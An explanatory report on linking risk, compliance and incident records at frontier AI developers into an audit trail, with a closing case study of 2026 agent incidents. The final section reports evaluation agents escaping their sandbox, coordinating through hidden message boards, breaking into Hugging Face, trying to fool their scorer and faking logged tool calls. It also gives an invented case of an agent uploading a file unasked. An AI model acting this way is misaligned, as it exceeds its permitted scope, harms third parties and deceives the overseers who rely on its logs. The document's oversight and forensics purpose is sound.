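# Consolidated recordkeeping of risk, compliance and incident data at frontier AI developers

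## What frontier AI developers record, and what a single audit trail would mean

Consolidated recordkeeping at a frontier AI developer means linking its records of risk, compliance and incidents, so that someone who has one record can find the others relevant to it. Linked records form a single audit trail even if they are stored in many databases. Developers usually keep these records separate, with test results held by the team that ran the tests, regulatory filings by the lawyers and system logs by the engineers. An outsider who wants to know why a model went on sale, or what it did afterwards, has to ask each group separately.

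Frontier AI developers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and counts as a developer any company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what one can do. Lawmakers instead set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model, or begun to, with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and puts stricter duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The safety duties of the European Union's AI Act start at 10²⁵ operations, so a company can count as a frontier developer under EU rules but not under California's. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises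 both sets of rules for laboratory staff.

### Risk, compliance and incident records

Risk records describe what could go wrong with a model and what the developer has done about it. They include tests for dangerous capabilities, assessments of the results, descriptions of safeguards, and the decision to release. A risk register combines some of this information in a running list of known risks, with an owner, level, safeguards and status for each. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round its safeguards, and that evidence about who may approve or stop a release lasts longest. An audit trail that linked a test from March to a release in September would mislead readers unless it showed both dates.

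Compliance records are meant to show that the developer has followed the rules. The central one is the safety framework, the developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. Under SB 53, as Kodama and Chen note, a large developer that departs from its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Compliance records also include transparency reports, audit reports and filings. For instance, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. That summary is a compliance record drawn entirely from the risk records.

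Incident records cover events that caused harm or broke a control. The most detailed records concern AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents with such agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), network logs and rejected tool calls, to the extent necessary for an investigation. They also want time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can rebuild an agent's trajectory, meaning its inputs, reasoning, outputs and tool calls in order. The file also includes the investigation report and a record of the fix.

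Much of the separation comes from the law. No single US federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, and older duties apply only in particular cases. A listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds requirements for frameworks, registration and incident reports. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, recommends tracking even these duties separately because they come from different provisions of the statute.

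Secrecy also limits what the public can see. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold some details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons, because criminals could use those details to get past the safeguards. The public can read a developer's framework but not the threat assessment behind it.

Keeping records separate has its own risks. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit bureau that suffered a data breach in 2017. It had written risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. A link from the register to the patching record would have revealed the missing patches, but only to someone who followed it.

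### What makes a record an audit trail

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from its beginning to its result. A developer can keep many logs and still lack an audit trail if the logs don't allow that reconstruction. For a model release, an audit trail would let an outsider see which tests ran, who read the results, who approved the release and on what grounds. A single audit trail would also link the release to any later incident involving the model, and link that incident to the risk register entry where the developer should have anticipated it.

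*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is a small example from outside frontier AI, a case study of a security-monitoring product with an AI component that can act on threats by itself. One thread of records links the risk of that autonomous action (RSK-102) to ten AI-specific controls, in addition to the ordinary ones for software changes and privileged access, and then to the evidence that the controls work: AI decision logs, records of human approval, a test report for the kill switch and a plan for undoing the system's actions. The pilot covered 30 risks, 65 controls and 27 legal objectives. A frontier developer would have to maintain such threads while its product kept changing; Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days.

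The custodian of a record is whoever stores it and decides who may read it. This is normally the developer, but it could be a regulator or a neutral body. The retention period is how long the custodian must keep the record. For example, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. In a federated record, the files stay with their separate holders but share identifiers, so that someone can search or compile them together. Two agencies have a federated record if they each keep their own file on an event and label both files with the same incident number.

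A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as an agent trying to reach an outside server and being stopped by a network block. Definitions of an incident differ, however. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts an event that hurt nobody, but could have, as a near miss. The three US agencies count it as an incident when an agent significantly oversteps its limits without instruction, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. During a test in 2026, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats this as a control incident, but a register that sorted by harm might list it as a near miss. Anyone merging two registers has to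 settle such cases first for the combined totals to be meaningful.

### The idea since 2020

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made an early and detailed case for audit trails in AI, noting that others had argued for the same thing under the name of logging. They wrote that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps from defining a problem through design and development to operation, which left nobody accountable for later claims about those systems. Aircraft had flight data recorders, and industries such as nuclear power had a functional safety standard, IEC 61508, that specified the audit trails they needed. AI developers could already produce much of the material for an audit trail, including code changes, logs of training runs and model outputs, but they had no agreed standard for it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommended that standards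 bodies work with academia and industry to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI.

Elsewhere, the same report treats incident sharing as a problem of incentives, because a company that publishes its failures bears the embarrassment alone while everyone else learns from them. It proposes a trusted third party that would collect the information under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names. A single audit trail combines these two proposals, so it faces the incentive problem as well as the technical one, since a log of training runs becomes embarrassing once someone links it to an accident.

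Standards for these records are still being developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for AI agents and extends the log to reasoning traces, including plans the agent considered and rejected. When agents from several organisations work together, it makes whoever runs the layer that coordinates them responsible for keeping the trail coherent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 were still calling for common formats for incident documentation and better preservation of evidence. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's next step is to study how logging practices need to change, which could lead to new guidance.

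### One developer, its regulators, its competitors

People who call for a single record may want to combine the records inside one developer, the reports one developer makes to its various regulators, or the records of competing developers. Each has its own obstacle, so success with one is weak evidence about the others.

A developer can consolidate its own records without a new law or a competitor's consent. The obstacle is the danger of giving the same people access to so much sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues find that auditors give better assurance when they can see technical material such as evaluations, logs and code, but that this access increases the risk to information security. Legal protection is a separate reason to keep files apart. National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, which helps protect the findings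 from disclosure in court. An investigation file that lawyers control is hard to link to a risk register that many employees can open.

A single developer cannot send all its regulators the same filing because their rules are incompatible. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from January 2027 New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and Illinois will also require independent audits. The EU code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. The lists of risks differ too. Kodama and Chen include harmful manipulation among the risks in the EU code but not among those in SB 53. A developer can draw all these filings from one internal file, but only legislators and regulators can replace them with a single filing.

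Self-interest limits what competing developers share with each other. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described one active exchange, about distillation, as a rare collaboration. Distillation is the training of a new model on an existing model's outputs, and the three companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing it without permission. A company has much less reason to give rivals its incident records, which describe its own failures, than to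 share information about a common adversary.

### Reasons for and against

The plainest reason to consolidate records, even within a single company, is to help investigators reconstruct what happened in an incident. An AI system may behave differently when they repeat the same conditions, a problem raised at the NIST workshop, so the original record may be the only good evidence. Consolidation also helps keep filings to different regulators consistent. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can break California's law, and a developer that drafts every filing from the same facts is less likely to contradict itself.

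Finding patterns requires records from many companies. One strange event can look like a fluke, as Hoefer observes, but a collection of near misses can show which controls keep failing. It also helps when several people report the same event. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had also filed.

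However, a record that links every weakness to its safeguard is more useful to a thief than any of its parts. It also costs money. In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues expect audits to carry some costs however efficient they become, and warn that responsible developers will be at a disadvantage if others do not take part. The same would hold for a shared record. Logs can also contain what users typed, which raises privacy concerns. National Law Review urges companies to work out, before an incident happens, how to preserve reasoning traces and tool calls while meeting their duties to minimise personal data.

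Exposure in court may be the hardest objection to meet, because it grows with the quality of the record. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few try to serve both learning and accountability, since the two aims tend to require opposite designs. People will not volunteer reports to an agency that might fine them for what they reveal. Wei and Heim suggest that anyone who wants both build separate systems.

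## Which records a single trail would contain and how they would be linked

International standards such as ISO 31000 treat recording and reporting as part of every stage of risk management, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) leaves them out to keep its survey manageable. An inventory for a single trail has to draw on lists written for other purposes. Three are detailed enough to use: a table of evidence for internal auditors, a set of fields for a risk register, and the evidence that US agencies want developers to preserve after an incident with an AI agent.

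### Three published lists

Gomez and colleagues give the longest list, with 13 items of evidence across five phases of a model's life. For governance, they want the safety framework, the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee, and a statement of how much risk the company accepts. For training data, they want records of its origin, privacy assessments and logs of what the filters removed. For development, they want saved copies of the model weights, the change history of the training code and tests for bias. Before release, they want tests for dangerous capabilities and full reports of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. After release, they want incident reports and "AI Audit Trail & SIEM Logs". (Security information and event management, or SIEM, software gathers security logs and searches them for signs of attack.) They use "audit trail"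 narrowly, to mean only logs from production systems.

Gomez and colleagues attach a sample check to each item on their list, and most of these checks need at least two records. In one, auditors compare the safety-tested weights with the weights in production to confirm that they are the same model. In another, they look for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern in the minutes. They might also trace a worrying output back to the training data behind it. Three of the checks concern decisions to release a model, but the list has no separate record of those decisions, so an auditor would have to find them in the minutes. The list also omits the risk register, which appears elsewhere in the paper as a planning tool. The register gives a rating, a trend and a date of last assessment for each risk, though three of its five sample entries have no date.

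Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, put the register at the centre. They suggest six fields for each risk:

- the person who owns it
- its level before and after safeguards
- key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger such as a model's score on hacking tasks
- the status of the safeguards, with key control indicators, which are measurable signs that the safeguards work
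- a mapping from risk indicators to the control indicators they require
- an action plan with deadlines and responsibilities

The mapping is the most useful field for a single trail because it already links a test result to a safeguard. In the paper's fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must keep its security at level 3 of a published scale. This is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Setting any two of the capability, the safeguard and the tolerated risk determines the third. An investigator who finds a score of 63% in a test report would know to look for evidence of level 3 security on the same date. Campos and colleagues admit that such numbers are hard to establish with current methods.

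The register that Campos and colleagues propose would still need some changes to be a good index to past events. It gives the risk level only for the developer's riskiest model, so someone investigating a smaller model would find the wrong model's level. It has no field for incidents. Campos and colleagues also want developers to update it continuously, which suits employees who need the current position but destroys evidence if each new entry overwrites the last. An investigator needs to see the register as it stood on the day the model was released.

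The US agencies' October 2026 document, "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", starts from an event that has already happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that official US documents now write "super intelligence" for AI because of a recent executive order. The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident, although the danger of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. National Law Review distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which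 a computer system or its information is the target.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an agent leaks a file because someone planted a hidden command in a web page it read (a prompt injection), the agencies count the action as instructed, and the event falls outside the definition. The record therefore has to include the task, the operator's rules and everything the agent read before it acted, because an investigator can't classify an event from the agent's actions alone.

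Besides the weights and logs described earlier, the agencies want developers to preserve intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the environment in which the agent ran. Without records of rejected tool calls, near misses would often be invisible, because a log of completed actions doesn't show attempts that a control stopped. Before a training run or evaluation starts, the developer should carry out a structured risk assessment, which may cover several runs. The developer should also define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions and, after an incident, document the decision to restart and the remaining risk it accepted.

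All three lists include evidence of risk, evidence that the developer's safeguards work, and some statement of the risk it accepted. Gomez and colleagues want the model weights so that auditors can compare the tested model with the released one, while the agencies want them so that investigators can examine what went wrong. Only Gomez and colleagues cover the training data, and only Campos and colleagues give each risk a named owner. The agencies are alone in asking for full trajectories, but they say less about the decision to release a model to the public, perhaps because of their audience. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

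None of the lists includes copies of a developer's filings to regulators, though the agencies tell developers to file any reports the law requires. A single trail should hold those copies so that a reader can compare what the company told a regulator with what its tests showed at the time.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, identifies another gap. The agencies tell developers to monitor the model, the harness (the software that runs the agent and its tools), the host computer and the network. They do not mention the identity layer, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. Its logs are especially useful because the agent does not write them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but participants at NIST's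 May 2026 workshop made a related call for stronger governance of the service accounts and credentials that agents use.

### The combined inventory

The table below merges the three lists and adds regulatory filings and identity logs. Job titles vary between companies, so the second column gives the function most likely to produce each record. The sensitivity ratings use Gomez and colleagues' scale, extended by analogy to records they do not rate.

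| Record | Who creates it | Question it answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and statement of accepted risk | Senior management and the board | What did the company promise, and how much risk would it accept? | Low to medium |
| Board and risk committee minutes | Board secretary | Who raised concerns, and how did the board respond? | Low to medium |
| Risk register, including old versions | Risk owners | Who was responsible for the risk, and how high did they rate it at the time? | Medium to high |
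| Origin of training data and filter logs | Data team | Where could the model have learned this behaviour? | Medium |
| Model weights and checkpoints | Training team | Is the model in use the one that testers examined? | High |
| Change history of code and settings | Engineers | What changed between the test and the release? | High |
| Dangerous capability tests | Internal testers or outside evaluators | What could the model do? | High |
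| Red-team reports and safeguard tests | Internal testers or outside evaluators | Which safeguards held under attack? | Medium to high |
| Release and restart decisions | The person who approves them | Who accepted the remaining risk, and on what evidence? | Medium to high |
| Deployment record (software, tools, permissions) | Platform engineers | What could the agent reach? | High |
| Agent trajectory, including rejected tool calls | The harness, automatically | What did the agent read, attempt and do? | High |
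| Network and identity logs | Gateways and account systems, some outside the company | Does independent evidence match the trajectory? | High |
| Incident and after-action reports | Incident response team | What went wrong, and why? | Medium to high |
| Record of the fix and the retest | Engineers and testers | Would the new controls have stopped the incident? | Medium to high |
| Filings to regulators | Legal team | What did the company tell the authorities, and when? | Low if public, otherwise medium to high |

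The least sensitive records mostly describe what the company meant to do, while the most sensitive ones show what the model and its safeguards did. Outsiders who saw only the least sensitive records would therefore learn mostly about the company's intentions. A link can be useful even to a reader who isn't allowed to open the linked record. For example, it can show that a capability test exists, which model it covered and when it took place, without revealing the results. Similarly, an auditor can confirm which version of the weights a test used without the weights leaving secure storage.

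### How the links work

A workable scheme needs shared identifiers for six things: the model version, the risk, the safeguard, the decision, the deployment and the incident. A developer could issue them in this order:

1. When training produces a candidate model, software calculates a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. This becomes the model version's identifier, so further training automatically produces a new one.
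2. Each risk in the register receives a permanent number. Each revision of the entry receives a date, and the old revisions stay on file.
3. Each safeguard receives a number and a version, because a filter with the same name may work differently six months later.
4. Every test report states the model version, the risk it concerns and the versions of the safeguards in operation.
5. A release decision receives a number, names the approver and cites the test reports and register revisions that the approver relied on.
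6. Each deployment receives a number that ties the decision to an exact package of weights, harness code, tools, permissions and safeguards. The harness stamps this number on every log entry.
7. An incident receives a number and cites the relevant log entries, which lead to the deployment. The fix and any filing to a regulator cite the incident.

The deployment number is necessary because the weights alone don't determine what an agent can do. The same model is much more dangerous with access to the internet and a company's passwords than in a sealed test environment. The agencies tell developers to recover from an incident by rebuilding from verified baselines of the harness code, software images and tool configurations as well as the weights.

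A record can cite only what exists when it is written, so its links point to earlier items. Software can index these links in reverse. If someone discovers that a test was faulty, the index would list every release that relied on it.

Putting events from different logs in order also requires synchronised clocks. Suppose an agent requests a connection at 14:02:10 and the network gateway refuses it one second later, but the gateway's clock is a minute slow. The refusal will appear to come 59 seconds before the request. If the agent makes dozens of requests a minute, the investigator may match the refusal to the wrong one. The US government's current logging rules for federal agencies therefore require synchronised timestamps, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

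Shared identifiers can also protect evidence from routine deletion. In a sample audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, the incident logs held too little of the conversation, and the company's normal deletion schedule had removed key data before anyone investigated. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. With the scheme above, opening an incident number could suspend deletion of every record with the same deployment number.

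### An invented investigation

Suppose a developer's coding agent uploads a customer's file to a public website on 9 September without being asked. The company opens incident INC-52, and an investigator starts with the log entry for the upload.

The trajectory shows that the gateway rejected the agent's attempts through two other websites before the agent succeeded through a site where programmers share software packages. Nothing the agent had read contained a planted instruction, so the investigator classifies the event as a control incident. If the third attempt had also failed, the event would have been a near miss, and only the rejected calls would have revealed it.

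The log entry includes deployment number DEP-31. The deployment record gives the fingerprint of the model's weights, which matches that of the copy on the server, and links to release decision DEC-18. The head of deployment signed that decision on 28 August, citing test T-207 and the latest register entry for RISK-9, unauthorised transfer of data. The test report shows that the same model tried to send files out in 3 of 400 runs. Safeguard SG-14, a list of websites the agent may contact, stopped it each time.

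So far the trail shows a sound test and a reasonable approval. But the testers used version 4 of SG-14, and DEP-31 runs version 5. The change history shows that on 30 August, two days after the approval, an engineer added the package site because customers needed to download software from it. The engineer did not notice that the site also accepts uploads.

The fix, CHG-77, lets the agent download from the site but not upload to it. Testers replay the incident trajectory against the new setting, as the agencies recommend, and file the result as T-231. A second decision, DEC-21, approves the restart and states the remaining risk. The owner of RISK-9 then adds a revision that cites INC-52, so that whoever approves the next release will see it.

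Without version numbers for safeguards, the trail would have shown only that SG-14 passed its test, and the investigator might have blamed the model or the approver. A reader who could see the decision but not the change history could make the same mistake. The investigation would also have stalled if the engineer had changed the list without recording it, since the links depend on people and software filling in the fields.

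### Tamper evidence

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the log since the incident. A common technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. In a chain, the software calculates each code from the new entry together with the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its code and H is the hash function. In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, a number stands for each entry's text. Starting from a code of 0, each new code comes from multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last two digits.

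| Entry | Number for its text | Calculation | Stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent requests an upload | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Gateway refuses | 45 | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3. Agent uploads through another site | 30 | 29 × 7 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to "Gateway allows", which has the number 46. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 30 for the second entry and 40 for the third, and neither matches the stored code. Deleting the second entry would change the last code to 14. An employee could easily evade this toy function, because changing 45 to 145 leaves the codes the same. Real functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit codes, are designed to make it infeasible to find a second text with the same code.

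Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every code after it, which produces a consistent chain with a false history. To guard against this, the developer must regularly give the latest code to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. If the auditor already holds 33, a chain that ends in 40 reveals the change. Entries made since the last deposit can still be altered undetected, so hourly deposits offer more protection than monthly ones.

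Privacy rules may require a company to delete a prompt that contains personal data, which would break a hash chain built from the full text of its entries. The usual solution is to build the chain from a hash of each entry instead. The company can then delete the text and keep the hash, and an auditor can still check the rest of the log. The auditor will know that the deleted entry existed and when, but not what it contained.

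A hash chain cannot show that a log is complete or that its entries are true. If the harness does not record rejected tool calls, the chain will pass every check without them. If an agent reports that no files left its environment, the chain can prove only that nobody has changed the report since. The TechRadar article recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and comparing it with logs from the systems the agent contacted. The agencies ask for logs that agents cannot reach, human verification of key facts, and a cross-check by models from a different family.

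CISA takes a similar position on AI tools that help analysts search logs. Its August 2026 guide for federal agencies, the Logging Reference Architecture, classes the tools' output as derived data rather than as an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). An AI-written summary of a trajectory may help an investigator find the right page, but the trail must still contain the trajectory itself.

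### One database or a federated record

A developer could copy all these records into one database, or leave them where they are and share only the identifiers and an index. One database makes searches simpler and allows a single set of rules for access and deletion, but it also gives an intruder one place to attack. CISA accepts that centralisation can improve consistency, but warns that a central store is weaker than a well-governed federated design if it strips away context, causes delays or creates "a fragile chokepoint".

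A company can lose context when it feeds all its records into one analysis platform. Such platforms often convert logs to a standard format on arrival, so if the company discards the originals, only the converted version remains. CISA advises against using a SIEM platform as the system of record for this reason and because of its cost. An AI developer that did so might keep a list of tool calls but lose the inputs that showed whether anyone had instructed the model to make them.

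The US government's experience also supports keeping logging requirements modest. In 2021 it told federal agencies to keep priority logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper cold storage. The Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for reaching the required level. Agencies cited staff shortages, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information. In May 2026 the White House budget office replaced the rule. Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* reports that agencies must now be able to search six months of logs and retrieve a year's worth, and may store them in separate places.

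FedScoop's *Logging has entered the AI era*, a commentary on the new rule, argues that central access matters more than central storage. Its example is a CISA dashboard that gives analysts a view across almost 100 federal agencies while the data stay with the agencies. This is good evidence that a federated record can work on a large scale, but the agencies belong to one government that can impose common rules. Their records are also all of a similar type, whereas a single trail at an AI developer would link records as different as board minutes and network logs.

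For a single developer, a federated record still looks like the better choice. The company has strong reasons to keep model weights in secure storage and legal files with its lawyers, so a complete central database is unlikely. A small central index could list each record's identifier, date, fingerprint and holder. CISA's distinction between searchable, retrievable and immutable data would help with costs. Recent agent logs need to be quickly searchable, old checkpoints can go in cheaper storage, and release decisions and incident evidence belong in storage that nobody can alter.

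The drawback is that every team has to follow the same rules. If the security team deletes its network logs after a month while the incident team keeps its reports for years, the reports will link to logs that no longer exist. The index should also record each deletion, with its date and reason, so that a reader can tell an expired record from a hidden one.

### Gaps in current AI logs

Developers can link only the records they have, and the NIST workshop found that existing logging tools miss much of the important information about AI agents. The workshop drew more than 400 participants, and NIST summarised the discussion in Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, conventional monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. For example, a network log might show an ordinary connection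 by an authorised account but not show that the agent had departed from its task. Participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning logs of how the agent arrived at an action as well as the action itself.

They also wanted detailed records of the models, data sources, agents, accounts and outside suppliers an organisation relies on. In the scheme above, this information would go into the deployment record. Without it, an investigator with a full trajectory may still not know which model version produced it.

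Much of the evidence may belong to another company. A business that uses an AI agent may depend on a model provider, a cloud provider and a reseller, each with its own technical records. Participants therefore called for contracts that include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. Similarly, when a developer's agent enters someone else's system, the victim may hold the best independent log of what it did there. The developer's internal trail will have a gap unless the two organisations exchange records. The agencies ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders.

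MeriTalk reports that participants also saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool calls for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to examine whether its log-management guide, SP 800-92, should cover model lifecycle events, the origin of data and forensic evidence. The guide has had no meaningful update in two decades, according to Mondaq, and NIST has set no deadline for the new work.

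## The agent incidents of 2026: what the logs showed and who was told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Neither company could explain the event from its own records. Hugging Face had a detailed log of an attack by an unknown AI system. OpenAI had weeks of evidence that its agents were getting round their controls, but didn't know the agents had attacked another company. The companies compared their evidence on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Other incidents that year took much longer to become known.

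### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. They work at the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI let them examine the agents' behaviour on its premises.

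Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. Roughly 700 later joined the attack. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's 26 August technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known stray file to the package store. |
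| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator access to the store. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
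| 5 July | After the store crashes, responders find signs of an administrator-level break-in. |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume with a rebuilt store. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent has attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affects OpenAI's data. |
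| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation. |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. The responders who investigated it found that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Yet the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise the message board's significance on 5 and 6 July, when other responders were repairing the same store. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The public learned of the May activity only later, when OpenAI staff described it at the Black Hat security conference (Fortune, *OpenAI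 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

### What each company's records showed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The company used the log to work out the order of events, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It could not tell which model was behind the attack, or whether that model was a hosted commercial one or one that anyone can download.

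Much of this evidence came from a code-testing machine that another company's customer had left open, and that the agents had taken over and used as a base. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while fighting the intrusion. It then matched them with its own platform logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Without the outside logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about what the agents did before they reached its systems.

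Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran a downloadable model on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A custodian of incident records would need to arrange a similar setup in advance.

OpenAI held the records from the other end of the attack:

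| Record | Holder | What it showed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Which systems the attacker reached | Who was running the agents |
| Agent logs from the outside machine | Another company's customer, then Hugging Face | Commands the agents sent | The agents' reasons |
| Message board, about 1.2 million entries | OpenAI | How the agents divided the work | Messages they exchanged elsewhere |
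| About 1,300 trajectories | OpenAI | The agents' reasoning and tool calls | The time of each action |
| Files from an outside storage account | A storage company, then OpenAI | Stolen Hugging Face credentials | How Hugging Face had responded |

The match on 20 July depended on details in both companies' records that nobody had designed as shared identifiers. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the outside storage account and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. The companies had been in touch since 17 July without making the connection, because OpenAI was asking as a customer and had not yet found the credentials.

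Joining the records also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face inferred from its own evidence that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The difference matters for prevention because a developer that accepted the first explanation might secure its answer keys but keep giving agents impossible tasks.

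### Defects in the trajectories

OpenAI's trajectories gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, with no times for individual actions. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available, so they estimated them. Most trajectories were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the test environment sometimes reset itself. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

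Agents also deliberately faked some of their tool calls in at least 96 trajectories, or about 7%, so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, and the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but Wijk and colleagues can't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed these fakes, because the entries were already false when they were logged.

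The volume of material was also a problem. Many trajectories ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and the investigators had six days on site. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They still think the investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI help.

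### Unanswered questions

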